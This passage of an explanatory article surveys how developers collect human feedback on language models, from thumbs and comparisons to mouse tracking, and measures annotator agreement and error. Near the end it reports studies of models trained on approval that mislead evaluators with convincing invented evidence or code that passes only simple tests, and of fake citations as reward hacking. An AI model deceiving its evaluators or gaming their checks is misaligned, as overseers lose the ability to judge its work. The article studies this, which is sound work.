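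Plain explanations can also hide the error. In a separate check of faulty programs, accurate explanations revealed the error in 52% of SQL cases and 67% of Python cases. IntelliExplain might describe the shop owner's faulty query as "Which customers placed their latest order more than 90 days ago?" A careful reader could notice that this leaves out customers who have never ordered. If it instead wrote "Which customers have not ordered in the last 90 days?", the question would match her request, so she would have no reason to object.

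### Accepting, editing and marking code

Coding tools can also collect feedback by recording whether users accept, reject or edit suggested code, without asking for their opinion. Accepting or rejecting a suggestion gives a binary label for one piece of code, which a method such as KTO could use. An edit produces two versions of the same code, and DPO could treat the user's version as the preferred one. If a programmer changed "INNER JOIN" to "LEFT JOIN" in the shop owner's query, the pair would show almost exactly where the error was.

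The shop owner can't make that edit, and if she accepts the query, her click is no better evidence that it is correct than a thumbs-up would be. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which beginners struggled to understand generated code and were likely to accept incorrect suggestions. Her later actions could be more informative, for example if she returns a week later to ask why Anna never received a discount code.

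Useful edits will therefore come mostly from people who can program, which creates a selection effect. Their edits aren't always corrections, since a user may only be changing a table name to match her own database. Training a model to increase how often users accept its suggestions could also lead it to suggest only short, obvious pieces of code, because users would reject those less often.

Another option is to have people mark the lines that look wrong. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, recruited ten students who ranged from beginners to experts, so this was not a study of non-programmers. The researchers used questions with known answers to estimate each student's reliability, and then combined their marks:

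$$P(\text{line is correct}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \epsilon_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, p_i is the probability that student i judges a line correctly, and ε_i is 1 if the student marked this line as correct and −1 if not. If two students with 60% reliability approve a line and one with 90% reliability rejects it, the line has a 20% chance of being correct, even though a majority vote would approve it.

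The reward for a program is the share of its lines that the system marks as correct. This measure is questionable because one wrong line can ruin a program. A ten-line program with a single fatal error would still score 0.9.

Training on these rewards had little effect. Across 17 models, the average share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by 0.2 percentage points on each of two benchmarks. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, that is about a third of one problem. Eight models improved on HumanEval, three got worse and six stayed the same. Wong and Tan call the improvements significant, but the figures don't support such a strong claim. The students judged code for only 15 problems per model, so a larger dataset might have more effect.

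### How much does detailed feedback help?

*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of feedback on the same programming tasks. The researchers shortened each task to a one-sentence summary that left out important details. A model wrote a program from the summary, received feedback and tried again, for up to five rounds. The researchers tested ten models on three benchmarks.

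No people took part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the user and saw both the full task and a correct solution, though its instructions told it not to give the solution away. The table has the average share of tests that the programs passed:

| What the model received | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task, one attempt | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Summary and its own criticism | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
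| Summary and a rephrased request | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |
| Summary and one sentence of feedback | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Summary and a paragraph of feedback | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Summary and suggested changes to the code | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

Suggested code gave the best results on two benchmarks, and a paragraph of feedback did best on the third. One sentence of feedback still brought between 68% and 88% of the improvement over self-criticism that a paragraph did.

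Some of the useful sentences required no knowledge of code, which is encouraging for people who can't program. One task was to calculate how long an airline passenger would wait for lunch. The simulated user could point out that the program served the seats in the wrong order, which a real user might also know. The paragraphs were more demanding. One explained that the program should first count complete blocks of four rows and then handle the remainder, which few users could work out from a wrong answer.

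The simulated user could also compare the program with a correct solution, and the exchange ended as soon as the code passed every test. A real user might keep asking for changes and break a program that already worked. The experiment therefore shows what models can do with well-informed feedback, and real users would probably help them less.

The simulated user sometimes misjudged whether a program was correct, but the next version often improved anyway. This may be because the feedback still included a requirement missing from the summary.

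### Finding a test that fails

A failing test is an input for which the program gives the wrong result. For the shop owner's query, a database containing Anna would be enough. Someone who can find one probably understands at least part of the problem, even if they do not know how to fix it.

Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, studied this in an introductory C programming course. More than 700 students each received three faulty programs. For each one, they first had to give an input that exposed the error, along with the program's wrong output and the correct output. All students then saw a failing test and a corrected program before they wrote feedback for an imaginary classmate.

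Students found a failing test for 68% of the programs on the easiest problem and for about 42% on the other two. Experts checked a sample of 300 pieces of feedback. The feedback was correct in 84.3% of cases when the student had found a failing test and in 68.0% when the student had not.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that looking for a test improved the feedback. Students who understood the program may have been better at both finding tests and giving feedback. A developer could still give more weight to feedback from people who can supply a test. The students were beginners who had spent most of a course learning C, so people who have never programmed would probably find fewer tests. Even when the students could see the corrected program, they were wrong 23% of the time.

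The researchers then trained two small models to explain errors in programs, using about 1,900 pieces of the students' feedback, including the incorrect ones. Given the same failing tests and corrected programs, Llama3-8B's explanations were correct 87% of the time after training, up from 57% with simple instructions and 72% with carefully designed ones. Phi3-3.8B's were correct 88% of the time, up from 55% and 80%. The test used only 30 programs, so the exact gains are uncertain, but both models gave correct explanations more often than the students they had learned from. Pădurean and colleagues suggest that training made the models more familiar with this kind of problem, and that their shorter answers left less room for mistakes.

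## Which feedback is easy to give, and which can a model use?

The shop owner can click a thumbs-down in a second, but a model learns far more from a failing test or a sentence such as "include people who never ordered". The feedback that helps a model most tends to take the most effort to give. Accuracy also matters, because a detailed reply can still be wrong.

### What counts as good feedback

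Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers on how people teach AI systems and condensed the papers' criteria into seven qualities of feedback. Ease is how little time and mental effort the feedback takes, and expressiveness is how well it lets people communicate what they mean. Precision is how consistently a person judges the same answer. Unbiasedness is freedom from errors in a consistent direction, and informativeness is how much the developer can learn from a reply about how to change the model. Definiteness is how well the developer can tell what the feedback refers to and how sure the person was. Context independence is how little the feedback's meaning changes with the circumstances.

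Metz and colleagues also describe a step that translates what a person does into something a model can train on. A button press needs almost no translation, but a model has to interpret a sentence. A simple sentiment classifier might reduce "Anna registered in spring and she isn't on the list" to −1, for negative, and lose the information that someone who registered is missing from the list.

| Form | Effort | Expressiveness | Precision | Processing before training |
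|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb | One click | Very low | Users disagree about what it covers | None for KTO |
| Star rating | One click, after placing the answer on a scale | Low | People use scales differently | Adjust for each rater, or convert to pairs and deal with ties |
| Comparison | Read two answers, then one click | Low; shows only which is better | Good for clear differences, poor for close ones | None |
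| Marked errors | Read closely and mark each fault | Medium; limited to the listed faults | Better on the type of fault than on its exact position | Train a reward model for each type of fault |
| Typed remark | Little if volunteered, more if requested | High | Depends on whether the user has found the real problem | Find it, interpret it and usually rewrite the answer |
| Edit or corrected example | High, and impossible for some people | High | Good if the person can do the task | Pair it with the original, or run it as a test |
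| Behaviour, such as mouse movements | None | None intended | Low | Train a model to guess the verdict |

The table's entries on precision come from different tasks, so they describe typical weaknesses and do not put the forms in order.

### Every reply as a choice

A developer who has thumbs, comparisons and corrections needs a way to use them together. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed to treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Their paper is about robots, but the idea also works for chat assistants. The developer has to specify which options the person had and what each option would mean for the model's behaviour. The second part is the grounding function, ψ. The probability that a person picks option c* from the set C is then

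$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

where r(ψ(c)) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for. The constant β describes how reliably the person picks the option with the highest reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they make fewer and fewer mistakes.

For two answers and a β of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gave the complete query a 73% chance of being chosen over the faulty one. That chance falls to 62% when β is 0.5 and rises to 95% when β is 3.

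In a comparison, the user sees both options. When users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they see only one answer, so it is less obvious what they are comparing it with. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore treat approval as choosing what the robot did over what the person expected, and disapproval as the reverse. Suppose two shop owners receive the same list, with a reward of 1. The formula predicts a thumbs-up 73% of the time from an owner who expected an answer worth 0, but only 27% of the time from one who expected an answer worth 2. Two people who agree about how good an answer is can therefore give it opposite ratings. KTO also measures answers against a reference point, but it uses the average of the model's own answers, not what each user expected.

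When the feedback is a sentence, the options are all the things the person might have written, and considering them helps the assistant interpret what they did write. A list of every customer in the database would literally satisfy the remark about Anna, but the owner could have asked for every customer if she had wanted that, so the assistant should look for a smaller change.

Developers can treat an edit as a preference pair, which assumes only that the person prefers the new version to the old one. They can also make the stronger assumption that the person prefers the new version to every other edit they could have made. If a programmer changed only "INNER JOIN" to "LEFT JOIN" in a query, the stronger assumption implies that he was also happy with the sort order. This yields more information, but it is false if he never looked at the sort order.

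Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may get the implicit set of options wrong, since nobody observes it, and so learn the wrong reward. This risk seems especially great with non-experts, who often have fewer options than a developer imagines. The shop owner can't edit SQL, so she can only accept a query or give up. When she accepts one, a developer who assumes she could have edited it might wrongly infer that no edit would have improved it.

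The same objection applies to what the paper calls meta-choice. A person who switches off a robot when they could have corrected it reveals something by choosing that form of feedback. But when the shop owner complains instead of correcting the query, her choice mainly shows that she can't write the query.

The formalism is still useful for combining feedback. If the replies are independent given the reward, developers can multiply their probabilities, using a separate β for each form of feedback so that unreliable forms count for less. They can also ask for whichever form should provide the most information for the effort required. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations worked best at first, and comparisons worked best later, for fine-tuning. But β can represent only carelessness. If people are biased towards tidy-looking queries, a low β reduces the effect of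 that bias but doesn't correct its direction.

### How much information a reply can carry

A reply chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, reached when all the options are equally likely. A thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers, carries at most 1 bit, and a five-point rating at most 2.32. Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking carries at most 4.58 bits. Splitting the ranking into six pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, doesn't produce 6 bits, because some pairs determine others (if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C).

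Real replies usually carry less information. If 90% of votes are thumbs-up, the average vote carries only 0.47 bits, because a developer could guess most votes in advance.

A correction can provide much more information than a thumbs-down. Suppose an assistant could write 16 different queries for the shop owner's request, each equally likely to be right. An accurate thumbs-down on one of them leaves 15 and provides less than 0.1 bits of information. A correction that identifies the right query provides all 4 bits needed to choose among the 16.

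All of these limits assume that people make no mistakes. If a person reverses a comparison at random with probability e, the most it can carry is

$$I = 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

| Share of comparisons reversed | Most information per comparison |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

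At an error rate of 30%, a developer needs at least nine comparisons to learn as much as one flawless comparison would provide.

Errors can also cancel the advantage of a more detailed form, so extra options are worth having only if people can tell them apart. If raters give the right number of stars 40% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other four at random, each rating carries at most 0.15 bits, about half as much as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that is right 80% of the time. Real raters probably miss by one star more often than by four, so their errors would lose less information than this.

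The formula gives the same 0.12 bits whether people are wrong 30% or 70% of the time, because a developer who knew that most votes were wrong could reverse them. Without that knowledge, the developer will train the model to make the same mistake.

### Designers who ranked, commented, sketched and revised

In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, a study at Apple, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off between speed and detail in feedback. The 21 professional designers who took part had between 2 and more than 30 years of experience. They were not machine-learning specialists, but they understood what they were judging, so differences between the results should reflect the form of feedback rather than a lack of design skill.

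The designers judged web pages that the model Qwen2.5-Coder had written from short descriptions. They spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks, in random order. For ranking, they chose the better of two pages. For sketching, they drew boxes or points on a page and attached a comment to each. The other two tasks were typing a list of comments on one page and revising a page in a drawing program.

The researchers then made preference pairs from all four. A choice between two pages was already a pair. For comments, a language model rewrote the page's code to follow the designer's suggestions, and the new page became the preferred one. Sketches were handled the same way, but the model also received the piece of code under each mark. When a page was revised, the revision became the preferred page and the original became the rejected one.

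Six members of the research team, all experts in human–computer interaction, looked at samples of these pairs without knowing where they came from or which page was supposed to be better. The last column describes what happened when the researchers used each kind of data to train Qwen2.5-Coder further:

| Form | Pages or pairs judged | Time for each | Experts agreed | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
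| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% | Worst of all, slightly below the original |
| Comments | 152 | 1.5 minutes | 57.3% | Little or no improvement |
| Sketches | 181 | 1.2 minutes | 63.6% | Best |
| Revisions | 64 | 3.5 minutes | 76.1% | Better than the original |

The designers made over 16 times as many choices as revisions, but the experts agreed with those choices no more often than would be expected by chance. Sketches probably did better than revisions because there were almost three times as many sketches. The remarks on sketches were also quicker to write than comments, at 42 characters each compared with 87, because a designer could point to a button instead of describing it. Comments written without marks tended to be broad, such as a complaint about poor information hierarchy, and the model may not have been able to use them.

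A rough calculation with the formula for noisy comparisons supports the same conclusion. If agreement with the experts is a fair measure of accuracy, the 64 revisions carry about 13 bits of information in total, the 181 sketches about 10, the comments about 2 and the 1,063 rankings almost none. These estimates are uncertain because the experts made only 695 judgments, or about 170 for each form of feedback if they divided them evenly. The true agreement on rankings could be as high as 56%, in which case the rankings would carry about 11 bits, almost as much as the revisions.

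The comparison also put rankings at a disadvantage. The researchers had kept only the 8 best of every 32 pages, so designers had to choose between two plausible pages. Each of the other pairs contained a page and an attempt to fix it, which should make the better one easier to spot. The same six researchers also judged the trained models, with only about 27 comparisons for each pair of models.

Metz and colleagues expected comparisons and rankings of observed behaviour to be the most consistent kind of feedback, because people have few options and a reference in front of them. The Apple results suggest that consistency depends on which pair is being compared. Professional designers can disagree about which of two decent pages is better, but still recognise the improvement when one page is a repaired version of the other.

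The feedback non-experts can give may depend largely on their tools. The designers changed pictures of web pages in software made for that purpose, without having to touch the underlying code. The shop owner can't repair a query, but she could add Anna to a list of results, much as the students in Zhong and colleagues' study labelled queries by choosing the right result.

### When more detail helps

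Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowd workers to mark errors in answers to factual questions. Workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, missing information, and facts that were wrong or that they couldn't verify against the reference passages they were given. The same group of workers also compared four answers to each question, judging all six possible pairs.

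Detailed feedback and comparisons each took about six minutes per question. Workers also agreed more about each type of error than about which answer was better overall. They did not agree on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers recorded only whether a sentence, or part of one, contained an error.

The training method gives a reward after each segment. If an answer has one false sentence and one true one, the false sentence receives an accuracy reward of -0.5 and the true one receives +0.5. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score, so the language model needs many examples to learn which sentence lowered it. In a separate experiment on toxic text, a single reward for the whole text reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.130, while a reward for each sentence reduced it to 0.081. The same automatic detector supplied both kinds of reward,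 so the larger reduction must have come from the more frequent rewards.

The reward model for missing information correctly predicted 70.9% of comparisons about completeness, while the one for overall preference correctly predicted only 57.2% of its comparisons. The final language model also gave more complete answers than the model trained on comparisons. On 200 test questions, workers judged its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest. They preferred its answer overall in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

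Developers also have to balance the separate rewards. When Wu, Hu and colleagues removed the penalty for irrelevant text, the average answer grew from about 102 to 179 words or word fragments, mostly because the model copied from the reference passages. They had carefully controlled the quality of their feedback, and they warn that "end users don't always give clean feedback".

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found no such benefit from detail in a study of image generators. It used about 5,000 images that people had rated from 1 to 4 for how well each satisfied a request. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 detailed attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, was funny or contained the right objects, and then combined these predictions into a single score.

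The direct model predicted new ratings better, and it didn't need the 12 extra labels. But the detailed labels came from other AI models, so the experiment shows little about how well people can supply them. The detailed labels did help in a second experiment with artificial preferences, where the researchers knew exactly which attributes mattered.

That difference may arise because a model that has to work through a fixed list of attributes can't learn about anything missing from the list. If people like an image for its composition but the form asks only about brightness, distortion and humour, an overall rating captures more of what they liked. The question-answering study fits this explanation, since detailed feedback clearly improved completeness, which was on the list, but had an uncertain effect on overall quality.

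### Feedback that takes no effort

Implicit feedback could avoid the trade-off, since users don't have to do anything extra. It also comes from people who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which should reduce the selection effect.

*Reading Between the Lines* tested this with Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's developers. Users gave a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns, and those turns came from 2% of conversations. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rate the sentiment of each user message after the first, from extremely negative to extremely positive, as a sign of how the user felt about the previous answer. They could do this in about 67% of conversations, since the rest contained only one user message.

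Most of the messages counted in the 67% figure were neutral. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, so the method found a usable signal in roughly 8% of turns, which is still 13 times as many as the thumbs ratings provided.

The main technical problem was that developers often paste error messages into the chat, and Gemini classified these as anger. The researchers added a second step to separate the user's own words from pasted text, after which the ratings matched human labels in 75% of a sample. The human labelers were also working from the messages, so this shows that Gemini rated tone much as they did, but not that its ratings captured whether users were satisfied. Message tone was related to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but only 32 turns had both a thumb rating and a clearly positive or negative message. Developers with more negative messages were also slightly less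 likely to return to the tool in the following weeks, with a correlation of 0.15.

Like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, tone shows only whether a user is satisfied, and the researchers note that a correct answer may frustrate a user who doesn't understand it. They did not train a model on sentiment, and suggest using it mainly to find conversations worth examining, which seems sensible.

Mouse and eye movements require even less of the user, who doesn't have to write anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded crowd workers' mouse movements and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking as they read answers from popular chat models. The workers picked topics they had probably heard of but didn't know well, asked at least three questions and, in about half the tasks, chose between two answers shown side by side.

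The researchers then tried to predict those choices. Reward models that saw only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used mouse and eye movements was right 64% of the time. It reached 63% without the eye movements and 61% without the mouse movements. A guess that is right 64% of the time carries about 0.06 bits by the formula above, compared with less than 0.01 at 55%. The relative gain is large, but each prediction is still weak.

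The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the examples they later tested on. A version that used every feature scored 61%.

Mouse movement is informative partly because people have to scroll through long answers and tend to finish the ones they like. On short answers, the mouse often stays still and provides little information. Some workers read steadily to the end, some reread parts, and others barely read at all, so a long reading time can have several causes. If the shop owner scrolled up and down her list looking for Anna, a model that had learned to associate reading time with approval could treat her search as approval of the list.

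To find out whether the predictions were useful for training, the researchers applied DPO to eight small language models. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10 before and after:

| Source of the preference labels | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions from text, mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Predictions from text and mouse | 0.35 |

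Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05. Adding gaze made the predictions more accurate but the trained models worse, perhaps because the webcam data were noisy. The poor result from the workers' own choices is also surprising, because the prediction models had learned from those choices. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that the predictions, unlike the workers' choices, came with a measure of certainty, so training could concentrate on the clearest cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that watching people works better than asking them. A developer would still have to ask some users for explicit choices to train the prediction model, and show users new answers to record how they read them.

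Privacy is a more basic objection. The workers agreed to the recording, and the researchers stored no video and removed identifying codes before releasing the data. But the researchers warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or even eye movements without consent. A user can keep her opinion to herself by ignoring the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but a product that records her mouse movements without asking takes away that choice.

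## How often are non-experts' judgments wrong?

Comparisons quickly become less informative as annotators make more errors. Researchers can measure the error rate only on prompts with known right answers, and most requests to a chat assistant have none. Studies of preference data therefore usually report how often annotators agree, which is much easier to measure.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two annotators each compare the same 100 pairs of SQL queries:

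| | Second annotator picks A | Second annotator picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks A | 40 | 10 |
| First annotator picks B | 20 | 30 |

They agree on 70 pairs, so their raw agreement is 70%. Some of that would occur even if neither had looked at the queries. The first annotator picks A 50% of the time and the second 60%, so by chance they would both pick A for 30% of pairs and both pick B for 20%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

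$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For these annotators, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.40, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa can be low even when annotators usually agree, if they give the same judgment to most answers. Suppose two annotators both accept 85 answers out of 100, both reject 5, and disagree on the other 10, with each accepting 5 of them. Their raw agreement is 90%. But each accepts 90% of the answers, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44. *SpecEval* (2025) had this problem when crowd workers checked whether models had followed written rules for their behaviour. Most answers complied, and the kappas were low.

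Raw agreement is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the number of options. Two people who answer at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

### Agreement in preference datasets

Agreement in the older datasets was modest, at 0.24 for the students who compared translations in 2018 and 0.49 for NVIDIA's unfiltered comparisons in 2024.

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev took 720 conversations, each with two possible answers, from a widely used collection of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. They recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course and gave them an hour of training. Two students judged each pair of answers, choosing the better one or "none". They made the same choice 59% of the time (kappa 0.40) and picked opposite winners in 19% of cases. The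 instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so some students were probably using different criteria.

The same students also rated each answer separately. When the researchers turned those ratings into choices, only 60% matched the choice the same student had made directly, which is about as often as different students agreed with each other. Some students may not have had a settled preference to report, a possibility that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues take seriously in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

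Experts also disagree with each other. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and the average kappa was 0.41. Agreement on a related measure was highest for law (0.50) and science and technology (0.48), where there is more to check, and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35).

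### Why agreement is not accuracy

If each of two annotators picks the right answer with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 71.4% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%. Two people who are each wrong about 83% of the time would agree just as often, but an accuracy of 17% is implausible for most tasks.

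The weak point in estimating accuracy from agreement is the assumption that annotators make errors independently. If two annotators agree on 71.4% of pairs, their average accuracy is 86% if they are right every time they agree and 14% if they are wrong every time they agree, because one of them is right whenever they differ. The agreement rate alone is consistent with any accuracy between these figures. Zhong and colleagues could check their students' choices against correct results, but nobody can do the same for a preference between two essays.

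The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on its labels. This limit is probably too low. If the experts' mistakes are independent, a model that always chose the better report would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts even more often.

### Crowd workers and experts

Comparing crowd workers with experts gets closer to measuring error. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) does this using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The paper looks mainly at the 2,885 pairs on which the members of each group agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, often because one group had called a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

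The 9.2% covers only the pairs on which neither group was divided, and these are likely to be easier than average, so it is not the crowd's overall error rate. For the whole dataset, Jha reports rates from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how he resolves disagreements within a group. The 2.5% seems to be the 265 or so pairs behind the 9.2% divided by all 10,461, so it is not evidence of fewer mistakes.

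The experts' judgments are also a poor standard for measuring errors, because the experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs. Jha also compared the verdicts of the researchers who built another dataset, MT-Bench, with those of experts they had recruited. Both groups were supposedly qualified, but they named opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 pairs where neither group was divided. This is almost the same rate as between crowd workers and experts in MultiPref, so lack of expertise may explain little of the disagreement there.

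Both groups in MultiPref ranked the six models in the same order because many of the differences between their judgments cancelled out in the averages. Jha warns against being too reassured by this, estimating that with ten models, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time. Matching rankings are also weak evidence about the quality of a reward model's training data, because the reward model learns from individual comparisons.

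Crowd workers do better when they can see everything they need to judge. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), they labelled whether TikTok content was hate speech. An expert who relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert's kappa with individual workers averaged 0.65, while the workers' kappa with each other averaged 0.47. This suggests that the workers' mistakes were mostly random and that the majority vote removed many of them. The check used only one expert and a small sample, but its result is much better than that of any of the comparisons of chatbot answers.

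### Confident, long and complicated answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They had five models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. Some hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and others told them to use simple or complex language.

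Crowd workers from the platform Prolific, all native English speakers with perfect approval records, then marked errors in 1,500 answers. Their instructions were to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The paper gives no time limit, but the workers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they must typically have spent less than three minutes on a pair. Looking up every fact would have taken longer and lowered their hourly pay.

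The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. Leaving out answers in which the model had refused the request, the two groups found these shares of faulty answers:

| Tone of the answers | False facts, crowd | False facts, researchers | Misstates the request, crowd | Misstates the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
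| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, which contained the most. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught at most 9% of the errors in assertive answers, 21% in ordinary answers and 57% in cautious ones.

These percentages are rough. The researchers' rates seem to be based on only 50 to 60 answers for each tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they appear to have used the crowd workers' most common verdict on each answer, which would leave out any error that only one of them noticed. None of this could plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

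Complex language had no such effect on how well the crowd found false facts, although people did give complex answers higher scores. Across all the answers, overall quality scores correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68) and perceived complexity (0.53). Good answers may sound more confident, so these correlations don't prove that tone raised the scores.

People also gave longer answers higher scores until the answers became repetitive. A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it contains more of what the user asked for, but it also contains more statements to check. Assertiveness kept the crowd from noticing some of the repetition. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of assertive answers, while the crowd found it in 1.2%.

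In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one group of crowd workers marked errors in 900 answers and another gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while false facts lowered it much less. A refusal is obvious, but a false fact affects the score only if the reader notices it. Invented references are an extreme case. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that readers can tell an answer with real sources from one that merely looks sourced only by checking, and that collectors of preference data skip this step because it is expensive.

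### Answers from a model trained to win approval

Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether, without that instruction, training on approval still makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. The researchers measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after the training.

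For one task, 35 people recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to questions about long stories. Each question had two possible answers, and the model picked one and argued for it. The evaluators had access to the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but could not read it all in the three minutes allowed. For the other task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. These students had some expertise, and people who cannot program would presumably do worse.

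The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model built for this task and once with one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The code model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks that the students tended to run. The table has the share of judgments that were wrong, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct:

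| Task | Wrong judgments, before | Wrong judgments, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance at judging them. People were no less careful than before, since they used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly more time on the programs. The trained story model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained code model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some passed every test a student had written while failing more of the real tests.

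Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model never saw the story. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. When they supplied the full stories to both models and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two experiments, although they found that the software had also cut about a third of the programming tasks short.

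*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that common training software shortens texts in this way, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents. This describes people fairly, but it doesn't explain why a developer would hide most of the story from the model that has to answer.

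The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models much more than the figures on human error. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so those figures have not been confirmed. But the human error rates from before the model was trained are informative whatever caused the later rise. Paid and reasonably skilled readers who had the source text were wrong about 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers.

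### Annotators who ask a chatbot

A paid annotator can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. A developer can't easily detect this, because a copied choice looks like any other. Dsouza and Kovatchev had small language models label the Anthropic pairs, based on the probability each model gave each answer. Most pairs of models had a kappa above 0.8, far higher than the students', but the models' labels matched the students' only moderately. If many annotators copied from similar chatbots, agreement would rise whether or not the choices were right, which could make the data look better.

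Chatbots also make mistakes that people don't. Jha tested three larger open models from 2026 on MultiPref, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. Changing the order reversed the model's choice in 24% to 45% of cases, depending on the model. All three models also agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, which makes them a questionable substitute for experts.

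### What errors do to a reward model

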